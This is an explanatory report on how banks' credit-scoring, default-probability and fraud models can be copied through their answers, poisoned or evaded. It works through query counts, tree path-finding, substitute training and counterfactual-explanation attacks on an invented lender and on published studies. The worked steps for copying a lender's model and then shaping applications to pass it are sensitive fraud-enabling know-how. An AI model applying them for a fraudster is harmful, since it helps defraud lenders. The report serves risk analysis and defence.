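# Model stealing and data poisoning as operational risks for banks that use machine learning

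## How do banks use machine-learning models, and where can an attacker reach them?

A machine-learning model here means a formula or set of rules that a computer program derives from past records, such as a few million old loans marked with whether each borrower repaid. Banks use these models to decide who gets credit, estimate defaults and spot fraud, so a copied or corrupted model can cost them money. Model extraction, or model stealing, means building a working copy of a model from its answers to chosen inputs. Data poisoning means tampering with training data so that the resulting model misbehaves in a way the attacker wants.

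An attack on a bank's credit model seems to fit two of the risk categories that supervisors use. Operational risk is the risk of loss from failed processes, people or systems, or from external events. Model risk is the risk of financial harm from decisions based on a model's output. In a February 2026 speech, the European Central Bank (ECB), which supervises the euro area's largest banks, described AI in general as no longer only a matter of model risk, and listed operational risk among the risks it now affects.

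### What the models take in and put out

A credit-scoring model ranks applicants by how likely they are to default. It usually uses each applicant's file from a credit bureau, a company that collects records of people's borrowing. FinRegLab's *Framework for Managing Machine Learning Models in Consumer Credit Underwriting* (2026), which the US non-profit drew up from discussions with large banks, lists the common inputs: payment history, the share of available credit in use, the age of the accounts, the mix of account types and recent applications for new credit. The model produces a score, and a lender might approve everyone above 700, refuse everyone below 600 and look more closely at the rest.

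The same score often sets the terms of the loan. In FinRegLab's example, a borrower with a score of 760 gets a mortgage at 6%, and a borrower with a score of 660 gets 6.7%. Card limits can vary in the same way, from $1,000 to $10,000. These terms help anyone trying to copy the model, because a quoted rate or limit reveals more about the score than an approval or denial does.

The second kind of model estimates the probability of default (PD), the chance that a borrower fails to repay within a set period, usually one year. The bank uses this estimate to calculate how much capital, or shareholders' money, it must hold against losses. The internal ratings-based (IRB) approach lets a bank base this calculation on its own risk estimates if its supervisor permits. In the "foundation" version, the bank generally estimates only the PD, while regulation fixes the other inputs, such as the share of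 a loan that the bank loses after a default (Alonso Robisco and Carbó Martínez, 2022, *Measuring the model risk-adjusted performance of machine learning algorithms*). The PD model's own inputs resemble those of a scoring model, but its output goes into a regulatory formula, where a higher PD generally means more capital. The borrower normally never sees the estimate.

International rules require a bank to run its business on the same internal ratings-based (IRB) estimates that it uses for capital. Alonso Robisco and Carbó Martínez note that the probabilities of default (PDs) used for capital must therefore be aligned with those the bank uses for any other purpose, including credit scoring. A corrupted PD could distort both lending decisions and the capital calculation.

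Fraud models check payments for unusual patterns in amounts, frequencies and counterparties, according to *Rising application of AI in EU banking and payments sector* (2025) by the European Banking Authority (EBA), the EU agency that drafts common rules for banks. The model typically raises an alert within moments of the payment, and a human investigator then follows it up. A criminal who tries a stolen card may therefore learn almost at once whether the attempt worked, whereas an applicant for a large loan can wait days for an answer.

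### An invented lender

The arithmetic is easier to follow on a small case. Take an invented lender whose whole credit model is one line:

log-odds of default = −3 + 2u + 0.8d

Here u is card utilisation, the share of the applicant's card limit already in use, and d is the debt-to-income ratio, the share of monthly income spent on debt payments. The lender refuses anyone whose PD exceeds 8%. The lender and its numbers are hypothetical.

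The odds of default are the chance of default divided by the chance of repayment, and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of that ratio. Modellers work in log-odds because these can take any value, whereas a probability must stay between 0 and 1. The formula PD = 1 / (1 + e^(−log-odds)) converts log-odds back to a probability of default.

Suppose an applicant uses 30% of the card limit and spends 40% of income on debt, so u = 0.3 and d = 0.4. The log-odds are −3 + 0.6 + 0.32 = −2.08, which means odds of about 1 to 8, or a PD of 11.1%, and the lender refuses. If the applicant used 10% of the limit and d stayed the same, the log-odds would be −2.48 and the PD 7.7%, and the lender would approve. The 8% cutoff corresponds to log-odds of about −2.44, so the lender refuses whenever 2u + 0.8d is more than about 0.558. That boundary is a straight line on a graph of u against d.

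This is a logistic regression, the traditional tool for credit scoring, though a real one has more inputs. Newer techniques drop the assumption that each input raises or lowers risk at a steady rate. FinRegLab gives the example of a recent missed payment, which may indicate much less risk on a card the customer hardly uses than on one in constant use. People who use a moderate share of their credit may also be safer borrowers than both those who have nearly exhausted it and those who almost never borrow. Tree-based models capture such patterns by repeatedly splitting borrowers into smaller groups and combining the results of many trees. Neural networks compute layers of intermediate quantities from the inputs.

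Newer methods can rank good and bad borrowers more accurately than logistic regression. Alonso Robisco and Carbó Martínez reviewed studies that compared the two on a standard measure of ranking accuracy and found gains of up to 20%. Their own test, on a public dataset, produced gains of up to 5%. But the newer models are more complex. A thief needs three numbers and the cut-off to copy the invented lender's model exactly, while a large collection of trees can't be described that briefly.

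### How widely banks use machine learning

Published figures for AI use in banks are very high but not very informative, because they cover everything from chatbots to document summaries and depend on what counts as AI. The EBA reported in September 2025 that 92% of EU banks were deploying AI, and conference slides from GLC Europe, an events organiser, give 88% for the large banks under ECB supervision. The EBA's *Special topic* chapter on artificial intelligence, which draws on a survey from spring 2024, counts regression analysis as an AI method, but Singh, Schupbach and colleagues (2025) note in *AI's impact on banking* that it is still unsettled whether logistic regression is AI under the EU's AI Act.

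The ECB's *AI workshops with banks 2025* (2025) covered 13 banks. Ten of them used AI for credit scoring, about 67% of all the large supervised banks that reported such systems in production, which implies a total of only about 15 banks. Ten also used AI for fraud detection, about 26% of the banks that reported that use, which implies about 38. The ECB's annual data collection covered 110 banks for 2024, so roughly one in seven reported using AI for credit scoring and one in three for fraud detection. Singh and colleagues add that the workshop banks mainly used tree-based models for both tasks, and neural networks mainly for fraud.

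*The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, 2026), a wider survey, found higher figures, with 57% of responding financial firms piloting or using AI for fraud detection and 54% for credit risk and underwriting. But both figures include pilots, and the industry sample had more fintechs (203) than traditional institutions (149). The ECB's numbers are probably a better guide to banks' live lending decisions, at least in Europe. In the United States, FinRegLab likewise describes slower adoption of machine learning in underwriting than in fraud detection, where it has been used for decades.

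Banks appear to use machine learning least in capital models, though the evidence is thin. Management Solutions' *Follow-up report on Machine Learning for IRB models*, which summarises an EBA consultation from before the AI Act, describes banks applying machine learning only to some steps of the IRB approach, mostly in developing PD models. A consultancy's survey, reported in Grant Thornton's *Regulatory Update*, found 6% of firms using machine learning for portfolios in which defaults are rare, but these are only one part of capital modelling. The ECB's guide to internal models first included machine learning in its 2025 version, according to conference material from GLC Europe (2026).

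The argument over definitions hardly matters to an attacker, who can copy or poison even a logistic regression. More banks therefore have models that can be attacked than have advanced AI.

### The life of a model, and who can touch it

To build a model, a bank first collects data from application forms, credit bureau files and its own account records. It then labels each past case with its outcome, such as whether a borrower defaulted within a year or a payment was fraudulent. Loan outcomes are slow to arrive, and the bank never sees them for applicants it refused. In training, an algorithm adjusts the model until its outputs match the labels as closely as possible. On the invented lender's records, training produced the −3, the 2 and the 0.8.

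The bank then validates the model, checking independently that it is sound and performs as intended. For capital models, the bank must also satisfy the supervisor. Alonso Robisco and Carbó Martínez divide validation into a mostly quantitative review of the statistical design and a mostly qualitative review of matters such as data quality and governance. After validation, the bank deploys the model by connecting it to real applications or payments. In cases discussed at the ECB's workshops, people usually made the final credit decision with the model's help, but small retail loans were often processed automatically. These loans are presumably the easiest products for an attacker to probe, because the answers come quickly and no loan officer sees the application.

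Eventually the bank retrains the model on newer data. FinRegLab describes banks' underwriting models as static between updates that developers launch by hand, and none of the 13 banks in the ECB's workshops allowed a model to keep learning after deployment. By contrast, some research on attacks, such as the survey *When AI Meets Wall Street* (Zeng, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), assumes that financial AI systems operate continuously, with continuous retraining as a typical feature. If a model is static between updates, a poisoned record has no effect on it until the next retraining, which gives the bank a chance to catch the record first. It is less clear how good that chance is, because the ECB also found that only a few of the banks effectively applied their data-management standards and adapted them to AI.

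| Stage | Who can touch it | What they can change or see |
|---|---|---|
| Data collection | Applicants, brokers, credit bureaus, data vendors | The figures on a form; whole files that the bank takes from outside |
| Labelling | Collections staff, fraud investigators, customers who dispute payments | The recorded outcome of a case |
| Training | The bank's modellers, software suppliers, cloud hosts | The assembled dataset, the code, the finished model |
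| Validation | The bank's validators, outside consultants | The test data and the test results |
| Deployment | Applicants, brokers, payers, partner firms with a connection | Inputs they choose, and the answers |
| Retraining | Everyone with access to data collection or labelling, and the bank's modellers | New records and new labels |

The table has no row for outside hackers because they can appear in any row, by breaking into a system or using someone else's login. Vendors deserve more attention than their place in the table suggests. Most of the ECB's workshop banks built their own credit and fraud models, but they often used outside data or open-source software, and cloud companies commonly hosted the models. The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024) found that a third of all AI uses at UK financial firms were third-party products. The share in 2022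 was 17%, according to Financial Reporter's *75% of financial services firms using AI*.

### What each attack requires

Extraction takes place once a model is in use. The attacker sends it queries, then trains a copy on the results. Each query consists of one input and the model's answer. The attacker needs a way to submit many inputs and see the answers, and a fair idea of which facts the model uses, but does not need access to the training data or the bank's internal systems. Extraction does not change the original model, so its performance figures will not reveal the theft.

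To poison a model, an attacker has to control some of the records it will learn from. The corrupted data enters during collection or labelling and takes effect when the bank trains or retrains the model. Zeng and colleagues distinguish altering the labels, altering the other data in a record and inserting whole new records. An ordinary customer can readily do only the last of these, by opening accounts and making payments. Changing stored labels generally takes an insider, a supplier or a break-in. Knowing the model's exact form helps the attacker choose which records to corrupt, but crude poisoning is possible without it.

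Evasion, the third attack, means shaping an input so that an unaltered model gives a wrong result. Like extraction, it happens once the model is deployed. The attacker needs control over their own input and some idea of the model's cutoff. The refused applicant above could move part of the card balance to a lender that does not report to the bureau. Recorded utilisation would fall from 30% to 10% and the PD from 11.1% to 7.7%, although the applicant would still owe the same amount.

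Security researchers call an attacker "white-box" if they know the model's inner workings, as a modeller at the bank or a vendor might, and "black-box" if they see only its answers, as an applicant usually does. Extraction gives a black-box attacker some of the knowledge that a white-box attacker has. Zeng and colleagues describe attacks in which someone works out misleading inputs on a substitute model and then uses them against a proprietary one, and a stolen copy makes a very good substitute.

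## How can a credit model be copied through its answers?

Copying a model through its answers can take from three queries to many thousands, depending mostly on the type of model and how much information each answer contains. An exact probability contains far more information than an approval or a refusal.

### Solving for the weights

A logistic regression that returns exact probabilities is the easiest model to copy. If it has n inputs, the attacker must find n + 1 unknown numbers, which are a weight for each input and a constant. Converting an answer to log-odds gives a linear equation in those unknowns, so the answers to n + 1 suitably varied queries are enough to solve for all of them.

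The invented lender's model has two inputs, card utilisation (u) and the debt-to-income ratio (d), so copying it takes three queries. An applicant with u = 0 and d = 0 gets a PD of 4.74%. The log-odds are ln(0.0474 / 0.9526) = −3, which is the constant. With u = 1 and d = 0, the PD is 26.89% and the log-odds are −1, so the weight on utilisation is 2. With u = 0 and d = 1, the PD is 9.98% and the log-odds are −2.2, so the weight on the debt-to-income ratio is 0.8. The attacker now has the whole formula, log-odds = −3 + 2u + 0.8d. The zeros and ones keep the arithmetic short, but any three applicants would do, provided they don't lie on one straight line on a graph of u against d.

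Finding the cutoff takes a few more queries. The lender approves the first of these applicants and refuses the third, so the cutoff lies between 4.74% and 9.98%. The attacker can submit an applicant whose PD is halfway between those values, see whether the lender approves it, and repeat with the narrower range. Six such queries narrow the range to less than a tenth of a percentage point.

*Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* (Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues, 2016) showed that this worked on real services. Amazon, Google and others had begun to host customers' models online and sell predictions from them. The researchers trained target models on public datasets, then copied them using only queries. Copying a logistic regression with two possible outcomes took 41 queries on average and 113 at most, and the copies matched the originals on every input tested. The number of queries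 needed does not depend on how many records the owner used for training, so training on more past loans does not make a lender's model harder to copy.

Models on Amazon's service were a little harder to copy, because by default the service sorted each numerical input into bands and gave every band its own weight, as credit scorecards commonly do. Tramèr and colleagues first varied one input at a time until the answer jumped, which marked the edge of a band, and then solved for the weights as before. Copying a model that predicted people's income took 1,485 queries and cost 15 cents. Small neural networks can't be solved algebraically in this way, but a numerical search for weights that reproduced the answers worked nearly as well. It took 5,410 queries on average to exceed 99.9% agreement with the original model.

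Lenders seldom tell applicants their probability of default (PD), which is the main obstacle to equation solving in practice. An attacker can use the quoted interest rate instead if the lender calculates it from the score with a smooth formula. If the lender has only a few price tiers, the rate reveals only a range for the PD, and the attacker cannot solve the equations exactly.

### Mapping a decision tree

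A decision tree sorts applicants into end groups called leaves through a series of tests, such as whether utilisation exceeds 35%. Everyone in the same leaf gets the same answer. The tree has no weights to solve for, so Tramèr and colleagues' path-finding attack relies on detailed answers, which often identify the leaf. If only one leaf has a PD of 17.3%, an applicant who gets 17.3% must be in that leaf.

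The attacker then changes one input at a time. Suppose an applicant with 50% utilisation gets 17.3%, and the same applicant with 0% gets 4.1%. Then there must be a threshold in between. At 25% the answer is 4.1% and at 37.5% it is 17.3%, so the threshold lies between those two values. Nine halvings in all locate it to within a tenth of a percentage point. Repeating this for every input gives all the conditions that define the leaf. Each threshold also leads to a neighbouring leaf, which the attacker explores in the same way until no unexplored leaves remain.

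The researchers tested this on a credit model, a decision tree with 26 leaves that they trained on a prediction service called BigML. The training data was German Credit, a public set of 1,000 loan applicants classed as good or bad risks. Using a second account, they recovered the tree exactly in 1,722 queries with the basic attack. BigML also accepted incomplete forms and answered them from the point where the tree reached a missing input. The researchers therefore started with an empty form and filled in one field at a time, mapping the tree from the top down. This took 1,150 queries and about ten minutes.

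Path finding works less well when many leaves share an answer. In the credit tree, two of the 26 leaves shared an answer, which made no difference. But in a tree that predicted how people like their steak cooked, 193 leaves had 28 distinct answers between them, and the basic attack matched the original on 92% of test cases. A lender that returns only "approve" or "refuse" gives two distinct answers for the whole tree. Tramèr and colleagues did not test their attack on trees in that setting, and it probably wouldn't work well.

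### Training a substitute

The most general method is to train a new model on the answers. This works on any type of model and does not require probabilities, but the copy is normally approximate.

The attacker's choice of inputs matters a great deal. Applicants far from the cutoff reveal little, because almost any sensible model would treat them the same way. Tramèr and colleagues describe a strategy called adaptive retraining, in which the attacker trains a rough copy on random inputs, finds the inputs for which the copy's predictions are least certain, queries those, and trains again. Against logistic regressions that returned only a yes or a no, the copy needed 827 queries on average to agree with the original on more than 99% of test inputs. An older method by Lowd and Meek, which searches directly for points on the boundary between yes and no, needed about 2,050 queries but was more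 efficient for an attacker who could make that many. Neural networks took far more queries to copy, with 108,200 per model giving about 99% agreement.

An attacker who sees only approvals and refusals can still copy the invented lender's decisions. With d fixed at 0, approvals turn into refusals when u reaches about 27.9%, and with u fixed at 0, they do so when d reaches about 69.7%. These two points determine the straight line between approvals and refusals, so after roughly 20 queries the attacker can predict every decision the lender will make. But the line does not reveal the PDs, because the lender would make exactly the same decisions if both weights were doubled and the constant and cutoff changed to match. A copy made from decisions alone therefore can't show how much riskier a borrower who barely passes is than one who passes easily, so it is no use for setting prices.

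An attacker may not need to choose the queries. *Linear Model Extraction via Factual and Counterfactual Queries* (Otto, Kurtz and colleagues, 2026) shows what any set of past decisions reveals about a linear model, which for this purpose includes logistic regression. Suppose a loan broker knows that the invented lender refused two applicants, one with u = 0.3 and d = 0.4 and another with u = 0.1 and d = 0.6, and approved a third with u = 0.1 and d = 0.4. Adding the refused applicants' values and subtracting the approved applicant's gives u = 0.3 and d = 0.6. The lender must also refuse an applicant with those values, whatever its model's weights are. The same holds for any combination in which the refused applicants have positive multipliers, the approved ones have negative multipliers, and the multipliers add up to one. A standard optimisation program can quickly check whether a new applicant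 fits this rule. A broker with years of records may therefore know many of a lender's answers in advance, at least if the lender's model is linear and has not changed.

Knowing the type of model helps an attacker copy it. Tramèr and colleagues copied one regression perfectly with 530 queries when the copy was also a regression. When the copy was a large neural network, ten times as many queries produced only 99.5% agreement with the original. An attacker who doesn't know the type can try several on the same set of answers and keep whichever fits best, without sending more queries.

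### Fidelity and accuracy

Most of the figures so far measure fidelity, the share of inputs on which the copy gives the same answer as the original, whether or not that answer is right. Accuracy is the share on which the copy is right about the borrower. If the invented lender's model exaggerates the risk of people with large debts, a faithful copy does too. *BarkBeetle* (2025), a paper on stealing decision trees, points out that accuracy is the easier goal, because an accurate copy doesn't have to reproduce the original's mistakes. The strictest goal is functional equivalence, in which the two models behave identically, or nearly so, on every possible input.

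The two measures can differ widely on credit data. *TabKD* (Pereira, Khadka and Lei, 2026) used records of 30,000 credit card customers, some of whom had defaulted. Its method needs no real customer data because it makes up records, varying them so that every pair of features appears in many different combinations of values. One of the target models was built with XGBoost, a popular program that combines many small decision trees into one model. The method's copy of that model reached a fidelity of 88.0%, compared with 69.5% to 85.8% for five older methods that had 9,600 queries each.

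The new method's copy had higher fidelity, but it ranked borrowers less accurately than a copy made by one of the older methods. The same experiments measured ranking as the chance that a model gives a random defaulter a higher risk than a random customer who repaid, so 50% is no better than a coin toss. The new copy scored 58.6%, while the older method's copy scored 68.9% with a fidelity of only 80.7%.

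The likely reason is that most people repay. About 22% of the customers in this dataset defaulted, so a model that predicts repayment for everyone is right about 78% of the time. One copy of a neural network in the same study had a fidelity of 90.9%, an accuracy of 77.8% and a ranking score of 52%. It may have simply predicted repayment for nearly everyone. A fidelity of 90% on credit data therefore means little unless we also know how often a copy that approved everyone would agree with the original model.

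Small errors also matter most close to the cutoff. If the invented lender reported its PDs only in whole percentages, the three queries from earlier would give −2.94, 1.95 and 0.75 instead of −3, 2 and 0.8. The copy would still match the lender's decisions for most applicants. But an applicant with u = 0.1 and d = 0.42 has a PD of 7.8% in the original and 8.05% in the copy, so the lender would approve the application while the copy would predict a refusal. These cases would matter to someone trying to get just under the cutoff.

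### Copying the tree ensembles that lenders prefer

The stronger tree-based models are ensembles of tens or hundreds of trees. Tramèr and colleagues suspected that ensembles would resist copying but did not test this. *TrEEStealer* (2026) describes ensembles as a common practical defence, on the grounds that an attacker who sees only the combined prediction cannot recover the individual trees.

However, a thief can copy the model without recovering its individual trees. If a hundred trees together always give the same answer as one medium-sized tree, that one tree is a perfect copy. *From Counterfactuals to Trees* (Khouna, Ferry and Vidal, 2025) presents an attack based on this idea and proves that it always produces a functionally equivalent copy, meaning one that gives the same answer as the original for every input.

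The attack relies on counterfactual explanations, which state the change in an applicant's data that would have turned a refusal into an approval, or the reverse. It goes as follows:

1. Start with the full range of possible applicants and query the one in the middle.
2. Ask for the nearest applicant within that range who would get a different answer.
3. The input that differs between the two reveals a threshold. Divide the range in two at that point.
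4. Repeat the process in each part. If a part contains no applicant with a different answer, it needs no further queries.

The paper's example has two inputs, each running from 0 to 1. The first query is at (0.5, 0.5), and the nearest point with a different answer is at (0.5, 0.4). So there is a threshold at 0.4 on the second input, and the attacker then examines the areas above and below it separately.

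In the worst case, the number of queries the attack needs grows in proportion to (n/p)^p, where n is the number of thresholds in the model and p is the number of inputs they are spread over. Khouna and colleagues compare this with the number needed by an attacker who already knows the model and only wants to confirm it, which is at least 2n + 1. With two thresholds on two different inputs, the attack needs at most 7 queries, compared with 5 for confirmation. With 20 thresholds spread evenly over five inputs, their formula gives 6,249 compared with 41, and with 100 thresholds over ten inputs it gives about 52 billion compared with 201. They prove that no other attack that works by repeatedly dividing up the range of applicants can guarantee a better ratio of attack queries to confirmation queries.

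In experiments, the attack needed far fewer queries than in the worst case. The targets were random forests, ensembles in which the trees vote, trained on COMPAS, a dataset about whether criminal defendants reoffend. Forests of 100 trees had about 6,900 nodes (tests and leaves) on average, and the attack copied them with perfect fidelity in about 130 queries. Across forests of different sizes, the number of queries grew roughly as the number of nodes to the power 0.38, so a forest with ten times as many nodes took about 2.4 times as many queries.

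These numbers probably don't carry over to a large lender. The COMPAS data had only five inputs, three of them yes-or-no facts, so even a huge forest can't draw many distinctions between people. A credit model may use dozens of inputs, most of them continuous. The paper also tested the attack on single trees trained on two credit datasets, where it usually needed orders of magnitude fewer queries than path finding, but the advantage was smaller for large trees on the datasets with more than 40 inputs. The paper's theory covers boosted ensembles such as XGBoost, but its experiments didn't test them.

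The attacker must be able to ask for the nearest different answer within a region they choose, which deployed services rarely allow, according to *CUTPURSE* (Magara, Zhang and colleagues, November 2026). The attack in that paper uses predictions instead, but it assumes that the attacker has some realistic records to start from, receives probabilities and knows the type of model.

The attacker first finds the quartiles of each input in those records to use as convenient test values, then mixes and alters a few records to reach unusual combinations. Next, the attacker takes pairs of records that got opposite answers and uses eight queries per pair to search between them for the point where the answer changes. The attacker uses the remaining queries to test records with single inputs moved just above or below the quartiles, and finally trains a copy on all the answers.

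With up to 1,000 queries, the attack reached 91.3% fidelity when copying a random forest that recommends crops and 73.4% when copying one that recognises handwritten digits. For single decision trees on the same tasks, the figures were 89.9% and 49.6%, so the forests were easier to copy. Neither task has much to do with lending, and both have ten or more possible answers where a lender has two, so the percentages are a poor guide to credit models. Even so, the results make it hard to rely on combining trees for protection.

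### What a stolen model is good for

The most obvious reason to copy a model is to avoid paying to use it. Tramèr and colleagues considered companies that charge for each prediction, where a customer who expects to make thousands of queries can save money by copying the model first. In lending, this threatens vendors that sell scores more than it threatens banks, which don't sell theirs. A rival bank could also save on development, but the savings may be modest because it would still need realistic applicant data to make a good copy and would have to copy the model again after each retraining.

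A rival could do better by looking for the lender's mistakes. If the lender's model gives two borrowers the same PD of 6%, and a default costs half of the loan, the lender has to charge each of them 3 percentage points to cover expected losses. If the true PDs are 4% and 8%, a rival that knows this can charge the safer borrower 2.5 points and still more than cover the expected losses of 2 points. The lender is left with the riskier borrower, whose expected losses are 4 points, and loses a point on the loan. To do this, the rival needs a faithful copy of the lender's model to predict what the lender will charge, and a more accurate model of its own to know when the lender is wrong. None of the experiments described here tested this use, and a rival might learn much of the same information from published rates and price-comparison sites.

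A fraudster can test thousands of invented applicants on the copy without the lender seeing any of them, then submit only one that passes comfortably. The copy does not have to be especially accurate. *A Survey on Resilient Machine Learning* (Kumar and Mehta, 2017) describes experiments in which Papernot and colleagues used substitute models to design misleading inputs, then sent them to online services. The inputs fooled the original models 84% of the time at one company, 89% at Google and 96% at Amazon. According to Tramèr and colleagues, Papernot's group aimed for substitutes that agreed with the original only about 80% of the time.

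Those experiments involved images, where an attacker can slightly alter thousands of pixels. A loan application has far fewer fields. But *Boundary on the Table* (2025) reports similar success on data in tables, using only the decisions returned by the target model and no copy of it. On eight models trained on credit card approval data, the attack produced the desired outcome in 95.7% to 100% of cases. Changing what a credit bureau reports is harder than editing a row in a dataset, so a genuine applicant could alter much less than these figures imply, though someone inventing an identity could alter more.

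Finally, a copy can expose the people whose records were used to train the original. In *LoMime*, Oksuz, Halimi and Ayday (2026) copy a model using only its decisions, then use the copy to infer whether a particular person was in the training data. For a lender's model, that would reveal that the person had borrowed there. Extraction can also leak information about customers as a group. On Amazon's service, the edges of the bands were quantiles of the training data, so finding them showed how the inputs were distributed.

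There is a good argument that stealing a credit model matters less than it seems, because a scorecard is a small part of a lending business. To use a stolen one, a rival would also need the same credit bureau data on each new applicant, customers who want to borrow, and money to lend. The copy would reflect the original lender's customers, who may differ from the rival's. Any competent team can legally build an ordinary logistic scorecard from its own records. Newer models are harder to build, but the modest gain in ranking accuracy that Alonso Robisco and Carbó Martínez found in their own test doesn't seem large enough to justify committing a crime and risking a lawsuit.

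This argument is fairly convincing for rival banks, but it doesn't apply to fraudsters, who don't need funding, customers or an accurate view of who will repay. They only need to know what the lender will approve, and they can learn that even from a copy made from yes-or-no answers.

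## Do the explanations given to refused applicants help someone copy the model?

Explanations can help a great deal if the lender gives exact counterfactuals. A list of the main reasons for refusal, which US law requires, reveals much less. European law falls in between, and a 2025 court ruling may push lenders towards counterfactuals.

### What a counterfactual reveals

The invented lender refuses anyone for whom 2u + 0.8d is more than about 0.558. Suppose it refuses an applicant with 50% utilisation (u = 0.5) and no debt payments (d = 0). The refusal alone shows only that this applicant is on the refusal side of the line between approvals and refusals. But if the lender adds that it would have approved a utilisation of 27.9%, the attacker has a point on the line itself, (u = 0.279, d = 0). If it tells another refused applicant, with u = 0 and d = 0.9, that it would have approved a debt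 ratio of 69.7%, the attacker has a second point, (u = 0, d = 0.697). Finding these two points from approvals and refusals alone took about 20 queries. As before, the two points are enough to predict every decision but not to work out the probabilities of default.

Sometimes one counterfactual is enough. Otto and colleagues prove that, for linear models, the number needed depends on how the lender measures distance to the nearest approved applicant. If it uses straight-line distance on the graph, the nearest point on the line for an applicant with u = 0.3 and d = 0.4 is about u = 0.144 and d = 0.338. The shortest route to a line meets it at a right angle, so the direction of the change reveals the line's slope. Here u falls by 0.1562 and d by 0.0625, a ratio of 2.5 to 1, the same as that of the model's weights, 2 and 0.8.

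If the lender instead minimises the sum of the changes, the nearest approved application differs only in utilisation, the input with the larger weight, which falls from 30% to 11.9%. That gives a point on the line but not its slope. Otto and colleagues show that p + 1 counterfactuals of this kind are enough for a model with p inputs, so 21 would be enough for a scorecard with 20 inputs. Advice to change one thing is also easier to follow, so in this respect helping the applicant doesn't conflict with keeping the model secret.

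A lender might add a margin so that a small error in the applicant's figures doesn't turn a promised approval into a refusal. This roughly doubles the number of queries an attacker needs, provided the attacker knows the size of the margin. All these results assume that the lender always returns the exact nearest answer and accepts any combination of numbers, including ones that no real applicant could have.

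### Experiments on credit data

When the model isn't linear, an attacker can train a copy on the counterfactuals instead of solving for a line. Aïvodji, Bolot and Gambs (2020), in *Model extraction from counterfactual explanations*, tested this on the records of 29,986 Taiwanese credit card users, with 23 attributes each. They trained a small neural network on two-thirds of the records to predict who would default, and gave the attacker about a sixth to use as queries. Each query returned the model's prediction and one counterfactual, and the attacker trained a copy on both.

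The copies reached a fidelity of 97.5% to 98.0% with 250 queries and 98.0% to 98.6% with 1,000 queries. A copy trained on 4,948 predictions without explanations reached only 88.5%.

The comparison probably overstates how much the explanations help. The copy made without them was right about 77.9% of customers, almost exactly the share who repaid, so it may have predicted repayment for nearly everyone. In that case, a copy that had learned nothing would also reach 88.5% fidelity. Counterfactuals also give the attacker equal numbers of predicted defaulters and repayers, because each record is paired with one that gets the opposite prediction. An attacker without explanations could have chosen more balanced queries, or searched near the decision boundary as Tramèr and colleagues did. *SoK* (Oksuz, Halimi and Ayday, 2026), a review of 25 attacks that use explanations, warns that many studies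 also change other parts of the attack, which makes it hard to tell how much the explanation contributed. Even so, the copy made with explanations reached 98% fidelity from 250 queries, which is very good.

Having realistic records to submit also helped the attacker. In a test on predicting income from US census data, Aïvodji and colleagues found that 1,000 queries gave a fidelity of 94% to 95% with realistic records and about 84% to 86% with randomly generated ones. They did not repeat this test on the credit data.

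Wang, Qian and Miao (2022), in *DualCF*, found that this method can put the copy's boundary in the wrong place. Suppose the invented lender refuses an applicant with u = 0.9 and d = 0 and gives the counterfactual u = 0.27, slightly on the safe side of the true boundary at 0.279. A copy trained on these two points tends to put the boundary halfway between them, at about 0.59, so it would wrongly approve someone with a utilisation of 50%. Wang and colleagues therefore submit the counterfactual as a new query and ask what would turn that approval back into a refusal. If the answer is u = 0.29, the copy puts the boundary between 0.27 and 0.29, at 0.28. They prove that for a linear model one such pair gives a perfect copy, provided that the change to approval and the change back to refusal both run at right angles to the boundary.

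They tested the method on two credit datasets. One was Give Me Some Credit, a public set of 150,000 borrowers, from which they kept all 10,026 who got into financial difficulty and an equal number who did not. The other, from the scoring company FICO, covered about 10,500 people with home equity lines of credit, which are loans secured on a house. The target model was a small neural network in both tests. With few queries, the new method produced more faithful copies than either Aïvodji and colleagues' method or copying without explanations. The differences shrank as the number of queries grew, because enough ordinary predictions also make a good copy, so on these datasets counterfactuals mainly reduced the number of queries an attacker needed. With few queries, counterfactuals chosen by straight-line distance also helped the attacker more than those chosen by the sum of changes, which fits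 what Otto and colleagues later proved for linear models.

A lender has little reason to tell approved applicants how they could have been refused. Withholding those explanations rules out the second step of this attack but does not prevent copying. *Model Reconstruction Using Counterfactual Explanations* (Dissanayake and Dutta, 2024) studies the more realistic case in which only refused applicants get counterfactuals. Dissanayake and Dutta trained the copy with a rule that treats counterfactuals as points near the boundary instead of as ordinary approved applicants. Their copies were more faithful than those made with Aïvodji and colleagues' method on all four real datasets tested, including the FICO data and a credit card default dataset.

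Curved boundaries are harder to copy when a model has many inputs. One of Dissanayake and Dutta's theorems covers the case where the approved region is convex (has no dents) and the attacker pieces together flat approximations from n random counterfactuals. The error shrinks in proportion to n^(−2/(d−1)), where d is the number of inputs. Halving the error takes twice as many queries with three inputs, about 23 times as many with ten inputs, and about 2,000 times as many with 23 inputs. The experiments needed far fewer queries than this suggests, probably because the attackers trained copies that could generalise from one region to another.

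Khouna and colleagues, who devised the exact attack on tree models, also ran the two older training methods against trees and forests. Approximate counterfactuals mostly produced better copies than exact ones, presumably because they were more varied. On the COMPAS reoffending data, which has five inputs, the copies from both methods matched at least 98% of a forest's decisions after 3,000 queries. A lender therefore can't rely on slightly inexact advice to protect its model.

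### What lenders must tell applicants

In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing rule, Regulation B, require a lender to notify a refused applicant within 30 days of receiving a complete application. The lender must give the specific principal reasons for the refusal, either in the notice or on request. Telling applicants that they failed to reach the qualifying score isn't enough. However, the official commentary on the rule suggests that more than four reasons are unlikely to help, and allows the lender to name a factor without explaining how or why it counted against the applicant. For example, the lender can give "length of residence" as a reason without saying how many years would have been enough.

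If the lender relied on a credit score based on the applicant's credit report, the Fair Credit Reporting Act also requires it to disclose the score and the main factors that lowered it. A score reveals more than a refusal does, but it often comes from an outside company such as FICO, and then it reveals more about that company's model than about the lender's.

EU law goes further for automated decisions. Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a person subject to a fully automated decision with serious effects can ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved". In a 2023 case about the German credit bureau SCHUFA, the EU Court of Justice held that producing a credit score can count as such a decision if the lender relies heavily on the score. A bank therefore can't always avoid this duty to explain by having an employee approve the refusal.

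In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, decided in February 2025, the Court considered what this information has to include. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. The Court ruled that the customer was entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually used to reach the result. A complex formula would not be enough, because most people couldn't understand it. But the Court suggested that it might be enough to tell the customer how far different personal data would have changed the result, which is very close to a counterfactual explanation.

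Lenders don't have to publish the formula, but one of the alternatives the Court suggested is the kind of explanation that helps an attacker most.

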